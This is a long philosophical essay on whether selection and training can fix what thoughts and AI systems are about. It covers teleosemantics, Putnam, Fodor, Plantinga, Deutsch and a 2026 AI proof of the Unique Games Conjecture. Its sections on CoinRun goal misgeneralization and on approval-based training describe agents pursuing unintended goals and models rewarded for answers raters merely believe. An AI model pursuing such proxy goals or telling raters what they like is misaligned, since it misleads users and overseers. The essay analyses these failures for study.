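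A system can also be computable but unpredictable. One example is the procedure of doubling a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeating. Each step is simple arithmetic, but an error of one millionth in the starting number makes predictions worthless after about twenty steps. Simon similarly argues that you can't reliably copy everything an artificial neural network will do unless you know its exact parameters, even though all the network does is compute.

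The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects to the word "impossible". Turing proved that no machine can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that assuming such a machine exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof about complex systems. They show at most that existing mathematics can't model such systems, and they rely on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that no future mathematics will. Rapaport replies that nobody before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen calculus.

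He also denies that a machine would need perfect models. People drive with a very incomplete picture of the road, and a self-driving car would be an improvement if it had fewer serious accidents than they do. I think this is the most important objection, because it would still apply even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about the mathematics.

### What success would mean for machines

If Lucas were right, the computational theory of mind would be false, and no Turing machine could have all of a person's cognitive abilities. But he allowed that machines might outdo us in almost every other respect, so the AI proofs of 2026 don't conflict with his argument. He also allowed that people might build a system so complex that it had a mind of its own, though he wouldn't have called it a machine. Penrose thinks that the brain depends on physical processes that no computer could simulate, but his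 argument doesn't rule out an artificial device that uses the same processes. If Landgrebe and Smith were right, engineers could never copy a brain in software, but they could still build programs for particular tasks, which Landgrebe and Smith's book doesn't dispute.

Even a sound proof that minds aren't computable would show only that every machine fails to match the mind somewhere, not that any particular problem is beyond all machines. A truth that one machine can't prove can be added to another as an axiom. The proof also wouldn't show that people are better at anything of practical importance. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it would have done so whether or not his mind was computable. A machine could surpass people in science, persuasion or war even if it couldn't prove its own Gödel statement.

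The proof wouldn't explain reason either. If part of the brain worked in a way that no Turing machine could reproduce, we could still ask what made some of its results correct and others mistaken. A reductionist could also accept that reason isn't computation and still explain it by selection. Penrose doubts that natural selection could have produced an algorithm for advanced mathematics, which was of no use to our remote ancestors, but he thinks it could have favoured a general, non-computational capacity to understand.

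## Can a history of selection explain what a thought is about and whether it is true?

Selection seems better able than computation to explain mistakes. A machine's circuits determine what it will do, but not which of its outputs are wrong. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart with a blocked valve is failing to do what hearts were selected to do. Biologists can say this without mentioning anyone's intentions. Some philosophers hope to explain false thoughts in the same way, as brain states that fail to do what states of their kind were selected to do.

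On a simpler theory, a brain state represents whatever causes it. Suppose cats usually cause a certain state in Joan's brain, but one evening a small fox does. We would say that she has mistaken a fox for a cat. The simple theory doesn't allow this, because the fox is now one of the causes, so the state means "cat or small fox", and any other apparent error would become part of the meaning in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains how an appeal to functions could solve it. If the state's function is to track cats, it still has that function when a fox causes it, so it misrepresents the fox. Similarly, a damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. On most of these theories, a thing's function is whatever things of its kind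 were selected for.

### Two accounts of the frog

Frogs dart out their tongues at small, dark, moving objects, which are usually flies. The frog's visual system signals that such an object is there, and the standard question is what this signal represents.

Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book did much to start the debate, looks at the part of the animal that uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system spread because it fed frogs, which it could do only when food was where the signal indicated. So the signal means "frog food here, now", and it is false if the frog snaps at a lead pellet.

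Karen Neander looks at the part that produces the signal. Frogs' eyes can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have kept them for responding to it. It kept them for responding to things that are small, dark and moving, and on her account that is what the signal means. The frog is therefore right about the pellet, and is wrong only when something else sets off the signal, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand. Neander also has to explain why the signal doesn't represent the light entering the eye, which causes it more directly. She answers that the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

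The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to show how much such accounts can differ. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and the mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's account, the state means that there are no snorf this way, even in a kimu that has never seen a snorf and couldn't recognise one. Pietroski thinks this is absurd, since the kimu would willingly join a crowd of snorf if someone put a red flag among them. Millikan accepts the result and replies that animals must be able to represent more than they can detect, or a tortoise could never think that there was food ahead.

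Both theories succeed in allowing for error, but they explain less about norms than one might expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their defenders regard these functional norms as purely descriptive, so nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. A failing heart, for example, hasn't broken a rule. If Brandom is right that a claim's content depends on what the speaker is obliged to defend, these theories leave out that obligation.

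### Putnam's dog

Putnam attacked the whole approach in *Does Evolution Explain Representation?*, another of his Gifford Lectures. Suppose dogs are born with a brain state that responds to meat and makes them try to eat it, and that this state spread because it got dogs fed. A dog then happily eats a vegetable-protein steak that looks, smells and tastes exactly like beef. Did the dog falsely believe it was eating meat, or did its idea of meat include such steaks all along?

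Putnam thinks the question makes no sense. A person who learns what the steak was made of will say that she was wrong to call it meat. She can do this because she has other beliefs about meat, such as that it comes from animals. The dog has no such beliefs, so nothing about it settles which of the two it had in mind.

The dog's ancestry doesn't settle what its thought is about either. We can say that selection kept the brain state because it signalled meat, or equally because it signalled edible stuff with a certain look and smell. Both descriptions fit every meal that helped a dog to survive. The absence of synthetic meat when dogs evolved doesn't decide between them, because there was no tinned meat then either, and few people would say that a dog is wrong about what comes out of a tin. Poisoned meat never helped a dog to leave offspring, yet nobody thinks that the dog's idea is of *unpoisoned*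 meat. Putnam concludes that "evolution won't give you more intentionality than you pack into it", where "intentionality" is the philosopher's word for being about something.

Millikan and Neander would both deny that the case is indeterminate. Millikan could say that the state represents food, since food is what helped the dog's ancestors, and Neander that it represents the look and smell, since these are what the dog's senses respond to. But the ancestry is the same on both accounts, so each needs an extra principle about which part of the causal chain counts to reach a definite answer, and that principle needs its own defence. Neander defends hers by its usefulness to the sciences of perception, which explain how an animal recognises prey by first explaining how it detects features like size and movement. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, which proposes its own solution, acknowledges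 that this problem has done much to persuade people that the project might be doomed.

Putnam also objects that evolution adds nothing to the explanation. To say that selection favoured speed in gazelles is partly to say that if the gazelles had run more slowly, lions would have caught them. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in other circumstances. But counterfactuals can explain what a word refers to without mentioning evolution. For example, people wouldn't normally say "I see a cat" unless they were seeing one. If that explains how "cat" refers to cats, it does so whether the habit came from genes or from school. This objection seems to overlook that the history is supposed to explain which failures count as mistakes. Present habits alone don't explain that. A man who regularly calls foxes cats would say "I see a cat" when he sees a fox, and his habit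 alone doesn't make that a mistake.

### Fodor on "selected for"

In a 2007 essay in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor argued that the theory of natural selection can't tell us whether a trait was selected for if another trait always accompanies it. His first example came from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. A dome that rests on arches has roughly triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. Spandrels are only a by-product of the arches, though they look as if they were put there for painters to decorate. We know this because the architect's purpose was to hold up the dome. Breeders also have purposes. When Russian scientists bred silver foxes for tameness over some thirty generations, the foxes also developed floppy ears and curly tails, but anyone could ask the scientists which trait they wanted. Nature has no purposes, so Fodor asked what could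 make it true that polar bears were selected for being white rather than for matching their surroundings.

Several philosophers and biologists replied in the magazine's letters pages. Simon Blackburn pointed out that two traits can always occur together even though only one of them is useful. Animals with eyes carry a little extra weight from the proteins in them, but they benefit from seeing, not from the weight. Tim Lewens quoted the philosopher Elliott Sober's 1984 definition, which says that there is selection *for* a property if having it causes success in survival and reproduction, and selection *of* whatever comes along with it. (In the first section's example, there was selection *of* the resistant bacteria's yellow pigment.) Lewens also described a test in which we dye polar bears green. If they did just as well, this would be evidence that selection had favoured warm fur and that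 whiteness had merely accompanied it.

Fodor answered that his critics had confused two questions. Scientists can find out what would happen to green bears, but natural selection can't take such possibilities into account, because it has no mind. "Selection doesn't focus: it just happens", he wrote. This is true, but Sober's definition doesn't require selection to take anything into account. A brick breaks a window because it is heavy, not because it is red, whether or not anyone considers light bricks or blue ones.

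Fodor's charge therefore fails where only one of the two traits contributed to success. It is much harder to answer where both did. White bears are camouflaged by being white, so both properties helped them to catch seals, and Lewens accepts that his test wouldn't separate them. Jerry Coyne and Philip Kitcher say that this doesn't matter, and call the attempt to discriminate finely among all traits "a mug's game". They say that if all the successful bears happened to be born on a Thursday, a biologist could rule that out as a cause, but she doesn't need to choose between whiteness and camouflage.

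The causal reply to Fodor is a good defense of the theory of evolution, but it doesn't help a theory of content, so it doesn't answer Putnam's objection. The thought that something is white differs from the thought that it matches the snow, and on green grass one would be true and the other false. The dog's case has the same structure, because the dog's ancestors found the meat they ate by its look and smell.

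### What training selects for in a language model

Training is also a kind of selection, so philosophers can apply a selection-based theory to machines. Williams (2025) does so in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* and argues that the two stages of training select for different things.

Pre-training scores a model only on how well it predicts text, so the model can score as well by predicting a false sentence that people often write as by predicting a true one. Probable sentences are often true, but their truth does not affect the score. In fine-tuning, people compare answers and may reject one because it is false or makes no sense. Williams concludes that fine-tuning selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate, and so can give a model the task of getting things right.

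He illustrates the difference with a model that answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Suppose the government moves the capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard and people keep writing "Warsaw". The model's answer is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but as accurate as before if its task is to predict what people write.

The same question arises about a network's internal states. Researchers have found that the relations between a model's internal states for countries and for cities partly mirror the relations between countries and their capitals. But they might instead mirror how often the words occur together. The two patterns agree for most countries but probably not for Australia, which people may mention with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Williams proposes altering the model's internal states to fit the facts better, then altering them to fit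 the word pairings better, and seeing which change improves its performance more. In a 2023 experiment, Chen and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. They pushed two models' internal states for cities away from the cities' true positions on the map, and the models became considerably worse at identifying which country a city was in. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues didn't test the rival explanation, based on word pairings. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

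Grindrod (2024) objects in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between having content and lacking it, since pre-training gives a model most of its abilities and fine-tuning adds relatively little. This was truer of models at the time than of recent ones, which go through much more reinforcement learning. Grindrod suggests asking what makes words meaningful rather than what makes mental states meaningful. A model's words could then get their meaning from the existing language they belong to, as a person's use of "Aristotle" does.

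Another proposal ignores training history altogether. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference, argues that a chatbot's function comes from the people who design, deploy and use it. If they use it to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. Parts of the network can have functions that nobody knows about. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because tiny mineral plates inside it resist cracks, and that is the plates' function even though the Romans didn't know they existed. The proposal fits how engineers talk about a faulty part. But it has the same drawback as the appeal to a calculator's designer, because it relies on people's intentions, and the content of those intentions also needs explaining.

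### Which systems have goals?

A heart has a function but doesn't pursue a goal. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that the kind of training a machine has had determines whether it has goals or only functions.

His example of a machine with only functions is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Its developers trained it by supervised learning, in which an algorithm compares each output with the correct one and adjusts the network to bring them closer. AlexNet's output for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

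His example of a machine with goals is DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. DQN's moves affect what it sees next, and nobody tells it which move was correct. It receives only the change in the score. For each situation s and action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow, and after each move it corrects the estimate in the direction of

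R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a game gives 10 points for opening a door and none for picking up the key. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction is made in full. When the system first opens the door, its estimate for that action rises to 10. The next time it picks up the key, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so its estimate for that action rises to 9. From then on it will choose the key over a coin worth 2 points, because the key leads to the door. Butlin thinks this sensitivity to what actions lead to makes something an agent, and that an agent's actions succeed or fail according to how much they contribute to reward over the whole episode.

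Engineers could also use supervised learning to train a second network to copy every move DQN makes. Butlin says the copy would have no goals, because its training did not depend on the results of its moves. This is the least convincing part of the view, because the two machines would behave identically and anyone playing against them would have the same reasons to describe them as trying to win. Butlin's distinction may be the right one for deciding which standards apply to a machine's behaviour, but it does little to help predict what the machine will do.

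Butlin applies the distinction to language models too. A model that has only learned to predict text isn't an agent, since its predictions in training never affected the text it saw next. It could become one through training in which its outputs affect its later inputs and the whole sequence is evaluated. Developers now train models in roughly this way to carry out long tasks, so on his account many current models probably have goals.

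### The coin at the end of the level

Even if training gives a system a goal, it may not be clear which goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

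After the agent became good at the game, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles, so it hadn't lost its skill. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward on every training level, so the researchers could tell the two goals apart only by moving the coin.

A further test distinguished "go right" from "reach the wall" by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end. The agent did so all 114 times it reached the wall.

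| Possible aim | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Wall that lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Gets the coin | Runs to the wall | Stops at the wall |
| Go right | Gets the coin | Runs to the wall | Carries on through |
| *What the agent did* | *Got the coin* | *Usually ran to the wall* | *Carried on through* |

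The training method used a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and so guides the learning of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and were no higher if a coin was in view. So one round of training with one reward produced two components that tracked different things, and neither tracked the coin.

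In another experiment, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to collect keys as a means of opening chests, but now it was in effect pursuing them as an end. Langosco and colleagues compare this to humans, who evolved by reproducing successfully but care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

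Later work has confirmed the result and shown how to prevent it. Langosco and colleagues had already found that putting the coin in a random place on just 2% of training levels made a large difference. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin on 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it on 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The small difference could come entirely from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, so its score doesn't show that it had partly learned to seek the coin.

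Moving right caused the first agent's reward, but only by taking the agent to the coin. Under Sober's definition, we can say that training selected for moving right or for reaching the coin, just as we can say either whiteness or camouflage was selected for. A theory like Millikan's would imply that it selected for reaching the coin, since that is why moving right led to reward. By that standard, an agent that runs past the coin is malfunctioning. But the standard doesn't predict what the agent will do on the next level, which is mostly what people who worry about the aims of powerful systems want to know.

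So we can't infer a system's aims from its reward, even if the reward is exactly what the developers intended and the system earns it every time. Training rules out aims that would have scored badly. To choose between the rest, someone has to think of the alternatives and then find a situation where they lead to different behaviour, just as someone had to suspect that the wall mattered before making it permeable.

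### Successful beliefs and true ones

Even if selection could fix what a belief is about, it might not favour true beliefs. Putnam observes in *Does Evolution Explain Representation?* that a person can ask both whether a thought worked out well and whether it was true. Villagers who believe that a marsh is haunted will stay away from it and catch less malaria. They could later discover that their belief was useful but false. Putnam thinks that no dog could make such a discovery, and that a dog's ideas can therefore be successful or unsuccessful but not true or false.

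The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga used the same distinction to argue against naturalism, which he takes to be the view that there is no God or anything like God. He accepts that people may have evolved. His target is the combination of evolution (E) and naturalism (N). If R is the claim that our mental faculties are reliable, the argument, in the outline given by Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, goes roughly like this:

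1. The probability of R, given N and E, is either low or impossible to estimate.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E therefore has a reason to give up believing R.
3. Nothing can remove that reason. (She would have to rely on the very faculties she has come to doubt.)
4. So she has a reason to give up all her other beliefs, including N.

Plantinga supports the first step by pointing out that selection acts on what animals do, and that false beliefs can lead to the right behaviour. His best-known example is a prehistoric man called Paul who wants to be eaten by a tiger. Whenever he sees one, he thinks it is unlikely to eat him and runs off to look for a better one. He is as likely to survive as someone who is afraid of tigers. Plantinga adds that if naturalism is true, the chemistry of Paul's brain moves his legs, and the content of his beliefs may make no difference. In that case, a given belief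 is as likely to be false as true.

Suppose someone has 100 independent beliefs, each with a 0.5 probability of being true, and she counts as reliable if at least 75 of them are true. Her chance of being reliable is about 3 in 10 million.

But the result depends almost entirely on the two assumptions. Beliefs aren't independent, because the same eyes and memory produce many of them. Imagine that the 100 beliefs come from four faculties, 25 from each, and that each faculty has an even chance of being always right or always wrong. The probability that at least 75 beliefs are true is then 5 in 16, or about 31%. If we keep the beliefs independent but raise the chance of each being true from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability is about 91%.

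The figure of 0.5 isn't a neutral starting point either. "The tiger is to my left", "the tiger is to my right" and "the tiger is behind me" can't each have a probability of a half, since at most one of them can be true. Selection can also work only on variants that occur. Paul's descendants would need a new pair of cancelling errors for snakes, another for cliffs and another for bad meat. It would be much simpler for a brain to register where the danger is and avoid it.

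Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, claim to find serious errors both in this argument and in an earlier one. The earlier argument used Bayes' theorem, which says that

P(N & E | R) = P(R | N & E) × P(N & E) / P(R)

P(R) here is the probability that our faculties are reliable before we take our background knowledge into account, so it may be much lower than the high confidence we now have in them. Suppose P(R | N & E) is 0.1. If P(R) is also 0.1, learning R doesn't change the probability of naturalism and evolution. Learning R would make them about ten times less probable only if P(R) were close to 1. In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga conceded that he had confused the prior probability of R with our present confidence in it, but said that his main argument was unaffected.

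Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, answers the main argument even supposing that the content of a belief has no effect on behaviour. He argues that there may be a conceptual link between what people believe and what they do. Suppose a certain brain state makes thirsty people walk south. If that state has any content, it is much more plausible that it is the belief that there is water to the south than the belief that there is water to the north. Selection favours thirsty people who walk south when there is water there, so it favours people whose belief is true. Plantinga would have to show that there are no such links, and functionalists think that there are.

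These replies work best for beliefs about food, water and tigers. They do much less to show that people are reliable about quantum mechanics or naturalism itself, since beliefs about these subjects made no difference to anyone's survival. A naturalist can answer that people check such beliefs with experiments and against one another's arguments, using abilities that evolved for everyday purposes. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on our ability to tell a good argument from a bad one.

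### Nagel on reasoning from the inside

Thomas Nagel's argument in *The Last Word* (1997) and *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) is about this ability, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of probabilities. Nagel is an atheist, although a Rotman Institute of Philosophy article mentions him as someone Plantinga influenced.

Nagel contrasts reasoning with perception. If I see a tree, I can regard my eyesight as a mechanism that evolution has made fairly accurate, and trust it for that reason. Now suppose I believe that all the shops are closed today and that the baker's is open, and I give up one of these beliefs because I see that they can't both be true. I can't justify my reasoning in the same way. If I tell myself that evolution gave me a reliable aversion to contradictions, I am already using logic to conclude from the facts about evolution that I should trust that aversion. I also didn't rely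 on any fact about my ancestors when I gave up the belief; I did it because I saw the conflict. Nagel concludes that we can't regard reason as merely a product of selection while we are using it, and that any account of its origin has to be consistent with our following logic because it is correct.

Dennett's account of reasons suggests a reply. He held that there were reasons long before anybody could understand them. A newly hatched cuckoo has a good reason to push the other eggs out of the nest, which is that it will get more food, but the cuckoo doesn't know this. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales". Much later, people who could talk began asking one another to explain their actions, and so learned to state and criticise reasons. If this is right, the ability to see that two beliefs conflict has a history like any other ability. People can use that ability without including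 its history as a premise in their reasoning, just as a chess player can play without thinking about how she learned the rules.

Dennett's reply shows that reason could have evolved. A person can see for herself that an argument is valid even if her ancestors' survival explains why she can see it. But Nagel is right that this explanation doesn't replace her own recognition that the argument is valid. If selection had given everyone a tendency to accept some invalid form of argument, the argument would still be invalid. A history of selection may explain why people can recognise valid arguments, but it doesn't explain what makes those arguments valid, which a complete reduction would also have to do.

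### Training on human approval

A version of the problem about success and truth arises for machines that learn from people's judgements. Cappelen and Dever (2021) begin *Making AI Intelligible* with an imaginary bank customer, Lucie, whose mortgage application fails because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. The bank tells her that the number represents how creditworthy she is, and she asks what makes it mean that. The programmers had trained the network on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores were close to those human assessors had given.

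If the assessors were too hard on people who had recently moved house, a network that made the same mistake would have scored better in training than one that judged those people correctly. Training rewarded agreement with the assessors, so it rewarded accurate judgments of creditworthiness only where the assessors were right.

The same is true of language models, and it complicates Williams's claim that fine-tuning selects against false answers because they are false. A rater can reject an answer for being false only if she realises that it is. She will rate a false answer she believes as highly as a true one she believes, and higher than a true one she doesn't. A frog that regularly mistakes pellets for flies will go hungry whether or not anyone notices, but this kind of training doesn't penalise an error that no rater notices. Where no program can check the answers, developers can move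 the coin by looking for questions on which the raters would have been confidently wrong and seeing whether the model gives the true answer or the one the raters would have liked.

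## Can searching through possibilities produce a new concept?

Selection can only keep variants that already exist. An antibiotic can't make a resistance gene more common unless some bacterium carries one. Some philosophers think every kind of search has a similar limit. They argue that a search picks the best of the available options, but that the greatest advances in thought came from people who introduced new ones.

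Doctors in Vienna faced such a case in the 1840s. About 10% of the mothers in one of the General Hospital's maternity clinics died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with about 4% in the other. Some doctors blamed overcrowding and others the air. But the safer clinic was the more crowded one, and both had the same air. Suppose a doctor had given each explanation a probability of 0.5, and thought this pattern of deaths had a probability of 0.02 if the air was to blame and 0.01 if overcrowding was. By Bayes' theorem, he should be two-thirds confident that it was the air. Neither explanation fits, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so the one that fits less badly becomes more probable.

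In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked at the hospital, thought of another explanation. A student's scalpel had cut a colleague's finger during an autopsy, and the colleague died of what looked like the same disease. Semmelweis guessed that doctors were carrying something from the corpses to the mothers on their hands. The midwives in the safer clinic did no autopsies. The first doctor could have used Bayes' theorem to work out how far to believe this explanation once he had thought of it. He could also have kept a place on his list for "something else", but that entry wouldn't have given him a reason to look at anybody's hands.

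### Conjecture and criticism

Karl Popper built his theory of knowledge on this point. He argued that scientists guess their theories, often boldly, rather than derive them from evidence, and then use experiments and arguments to find errors in them. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch applies this to all thinking, including how people learn from one another. Suppose a girl watches a man cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To copy him sensibly, she has to guess that he wants to light a fire and how each action helps. Deutsch says that Bayesian updating can adjust the guesses she already has or choose among them, but can't give her a new one.

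Deutsch thinks rewards make matters worse. Chess programs have improved since Turing designed one in 1948 because programmers kept narrowing the search to moves likely to lead to a win. A machine that could think might learn chess, but it might also play for the most interesting position or invent a different game. Deutsch says a stream of rewards and punishments from outside would be "poison" to such a machine, as it is to human creativity. If every thought has to succeed by a fixed standard, nobody explores the thoughts that would change the standard.

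Deutsch takes his evidence from prehistory, when people invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. He attributes this to cultures that punished any departure from custom. His explanation is speculative, since small and scattered populations might also account for the lack of invention, though he denies that population was ever the biggest factor.

Deutsch holds that "all thinking is a form of computation" and that people could build a machine with general intelligence, but he denies that intelligence is the optimisation of a fixed measure.

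Deutsch is right that updating doesn't supply hypotheses, but every working system also has something that generates them. New candidates are easy to produce, as Ashby showed with his molecules. Mutation also produces genes that never existed before, without anyone thinking of them. The hard part is getting a good guess among the first few. Deutsch says that this takes creativity, but he doesn't explain how creative people do it.

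### Predicting without concepts

Solomonoff's method seems to avoid the missing-hypothesis problem because it starts with every possible program, so Semmelweis's explanation would have been included from the beginning in some form. Pete Wolfendale, in the Aeon essay on artificial minds, objects that these programs aren't hypotheses in the ordinary sense. Each one predicts the learner's whole stream of observations and needn't have any part about water, proteins or the orbit of a planet.

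Astronomers in the 1840s found that Uranus was not quite where Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They could do this because they could change one part of their theory and keep the rest. Solomonoff's method discards an entire program at the first wrong bit. Its predictions recover because its list also includes a longer program that adds a correction to the old one. If the correction takes 20 bits, the longer program starts with about a millionth of the old one's weight and takes over when the old one fails, but the method never has to represent the correction as a planet.

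A reductionist can reply that a short program for predicting the night sky would probably contain something that works like the concept of a planet, since tracking a few bodies takes fewer bits than listing every point of light. This is plausible, because Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves and still developed an internal record of the board. However, a predictor with unlimited computing power gains nothing by dividing the world into separate things to think about. People do this because they can't consider everything at once. If concepts are tools for limited thinkers, studying a learner without limits is a poor way to understand how anyone forms them.

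### Framing a problem

Wolfendale also distinguishes solving a problem from framing it. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He says its success depended entirely on how scientists had represented the problem, including how they formatted the data on known proteins. The scientists did the hard work of marking out the possible solutions, and the program did the easier work of searching through them. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaZero can beat any human chess player, but it searches only legal chess moves, so it would never come up with a way to win outside the game, such as bribing a judge.

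A well-known puzzle shows how much the framing of a problem can matter. It asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. A program that tries one arrangement after another will need a very long time to establish that none works. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one of each, so the dominoes can't cover the board. If the board were plain, somebody would first have to think of colouring the squares.

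A search can find this framing too. A program could look for a way to number the squares so that any two neighbours add up to zero. It would arrive at +1 and −1 in a chessboard pattern. The remaining squares would then add up to 2 or −2, whereas the squares covered by 31 dominoes must add up to 0. A programmer would have to tell the program to look for such numbers, unless it found that idea by searching through ways of approaching puzzles. But each wider search also needs a problem space, and Newell and Simon left unanswered where a problem space comes from.

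### Changing the rules of thought

Wolfendale says that John Haugeland and John Vervaeke, who both follow Dreyfus, use a regress to argue that algorithms can't account for such changes. Suppose rules govern a person's thinking and she changes them. If she follows a further rule to do so, she could change that rule too, but she would need another rule to change it, and so on. They conclude that some changes to the rules of thought don't follow rules, so no algorithm could make them.

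The regress begins only if every rule has to be open to change by another rule. A thinker can instead have one fixed procedure for revising the rest. In the 1830s the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton showed that complex numbers, which include a square root of −1, are just pairs of ordinary numbers with an unusual rule for multiplying:

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

The pair (0, 1) times itself gives (−1, 0), which stands for −1. Hamilton spent years failing to find a similar rule for multiplying triples. In 1843 he succeeded using four-part numbers, by dropping the requirement that x times y always equals y times x. Mathematicians had considered that requirement part of what multiplication is, so dropping it changed the rules. But he could have made that change by following a fixed rule, "if nothing meets all your requirements, drop one and try again".

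So the regress shows only that a thinker who revises rules by following rules must leave something fixed while doing so. This may well be true of people, who don't choose how their brain cells strengthen or weaken their connections. Wolfendale complains that Haugeland and Vervaeke don't offer another mechanism. If a change of mind follows no rule, they need to explain what makes it better than a random one.

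### Every definition is on some list

Reductionists can generalise from Hamilton's pairs and argue that search can reach any new concept that people can explain in writing. A definition of 200 letters and spaces is one of 27^200 possible strings, or about 10^286, and a machine that printed them one by one would eventually print the definition.

This answers the claim that search can't reach a new concept even in principle, but it explains very little about creativity. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so no machine will ever finish the list. People want to know how a thinker arrives at a good definition after a few hundred attempts. Put this way, the two sides disagree about how much computation the search takes and what guides it. Deutsch grants that the quest for understanding is, in the broadest sense, a search through a space of ideas too large to exhaust.

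He adds that this search has no predetermined objective, because people invent and revise their objectives as they go. That is a better objection than the one about missing hypotheses. A machine that printed Hamilton's rule for multiplying pairs would also print endless useless rules, and it would need some criterion for stopping at his. Mathematicians have no exact test for whether a definition is worth having, as they do for whether a proof is correct. One good sign is that the definition makes later arguments much shorter, as the colouring did for the dominoes.

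### The Unique Games proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results from its AI models, which put these claims to a severe test. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is roughly the idea that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

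Suppose you are colouring a map, and each rule determines a country's colour from its neighbour's. One rule might make Spain green if France is red, blue if France is green, and red if France is blue. You can easily find out whether any colouring satisfies every rule by trying each colour for one country and following the rules from there. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard once a few rules have to fail. According to his conjecture, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell maps where some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from maps where no colouring satisfies more than 1%. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

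Proofs in this field often depend on a code, a way of writing each colour as a long string of bits. With a good code, a test can catch most strings that don't stand for a colour by reading only a few of their bits. The best-known code, the long code, uses 2^k bits for k colours, so ten colours need strings of 1,024 bits.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages about the proof from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards one for years. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". It used a strange recursive construction instead of the long code or the short code, a more compact alternative. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI.

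The new code was not among the options that specialists were considering. A search can produce such a thing because a mathematician or a program may define a new object at any point in a proof. The code can be a new concept even though it is an arrangement of familiar ideas, such as strings, recursion and random tests. Hamilton's numbers are too, and few people would deny that he had a new concept. The proof therefore refutes the claim that machines can only choose among possibilities that people have already formulated.

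One of today's models invented a construction that the experts had not found, which also counts against part of what Deutsch says about reward. He expected that anyone who wanted to build a thinking machine would have to stop setting testable objectives and training programs to meet them, but developers train today's models partly in that way.

His claim that reward can't lead to *explanations* holds up better. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs. A proof can show that something is true without giving anyone much idea why. The model's goal was also fixed in advance, as checkmate is in chess, though the route to it was new.

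### The Riemann hypothesis

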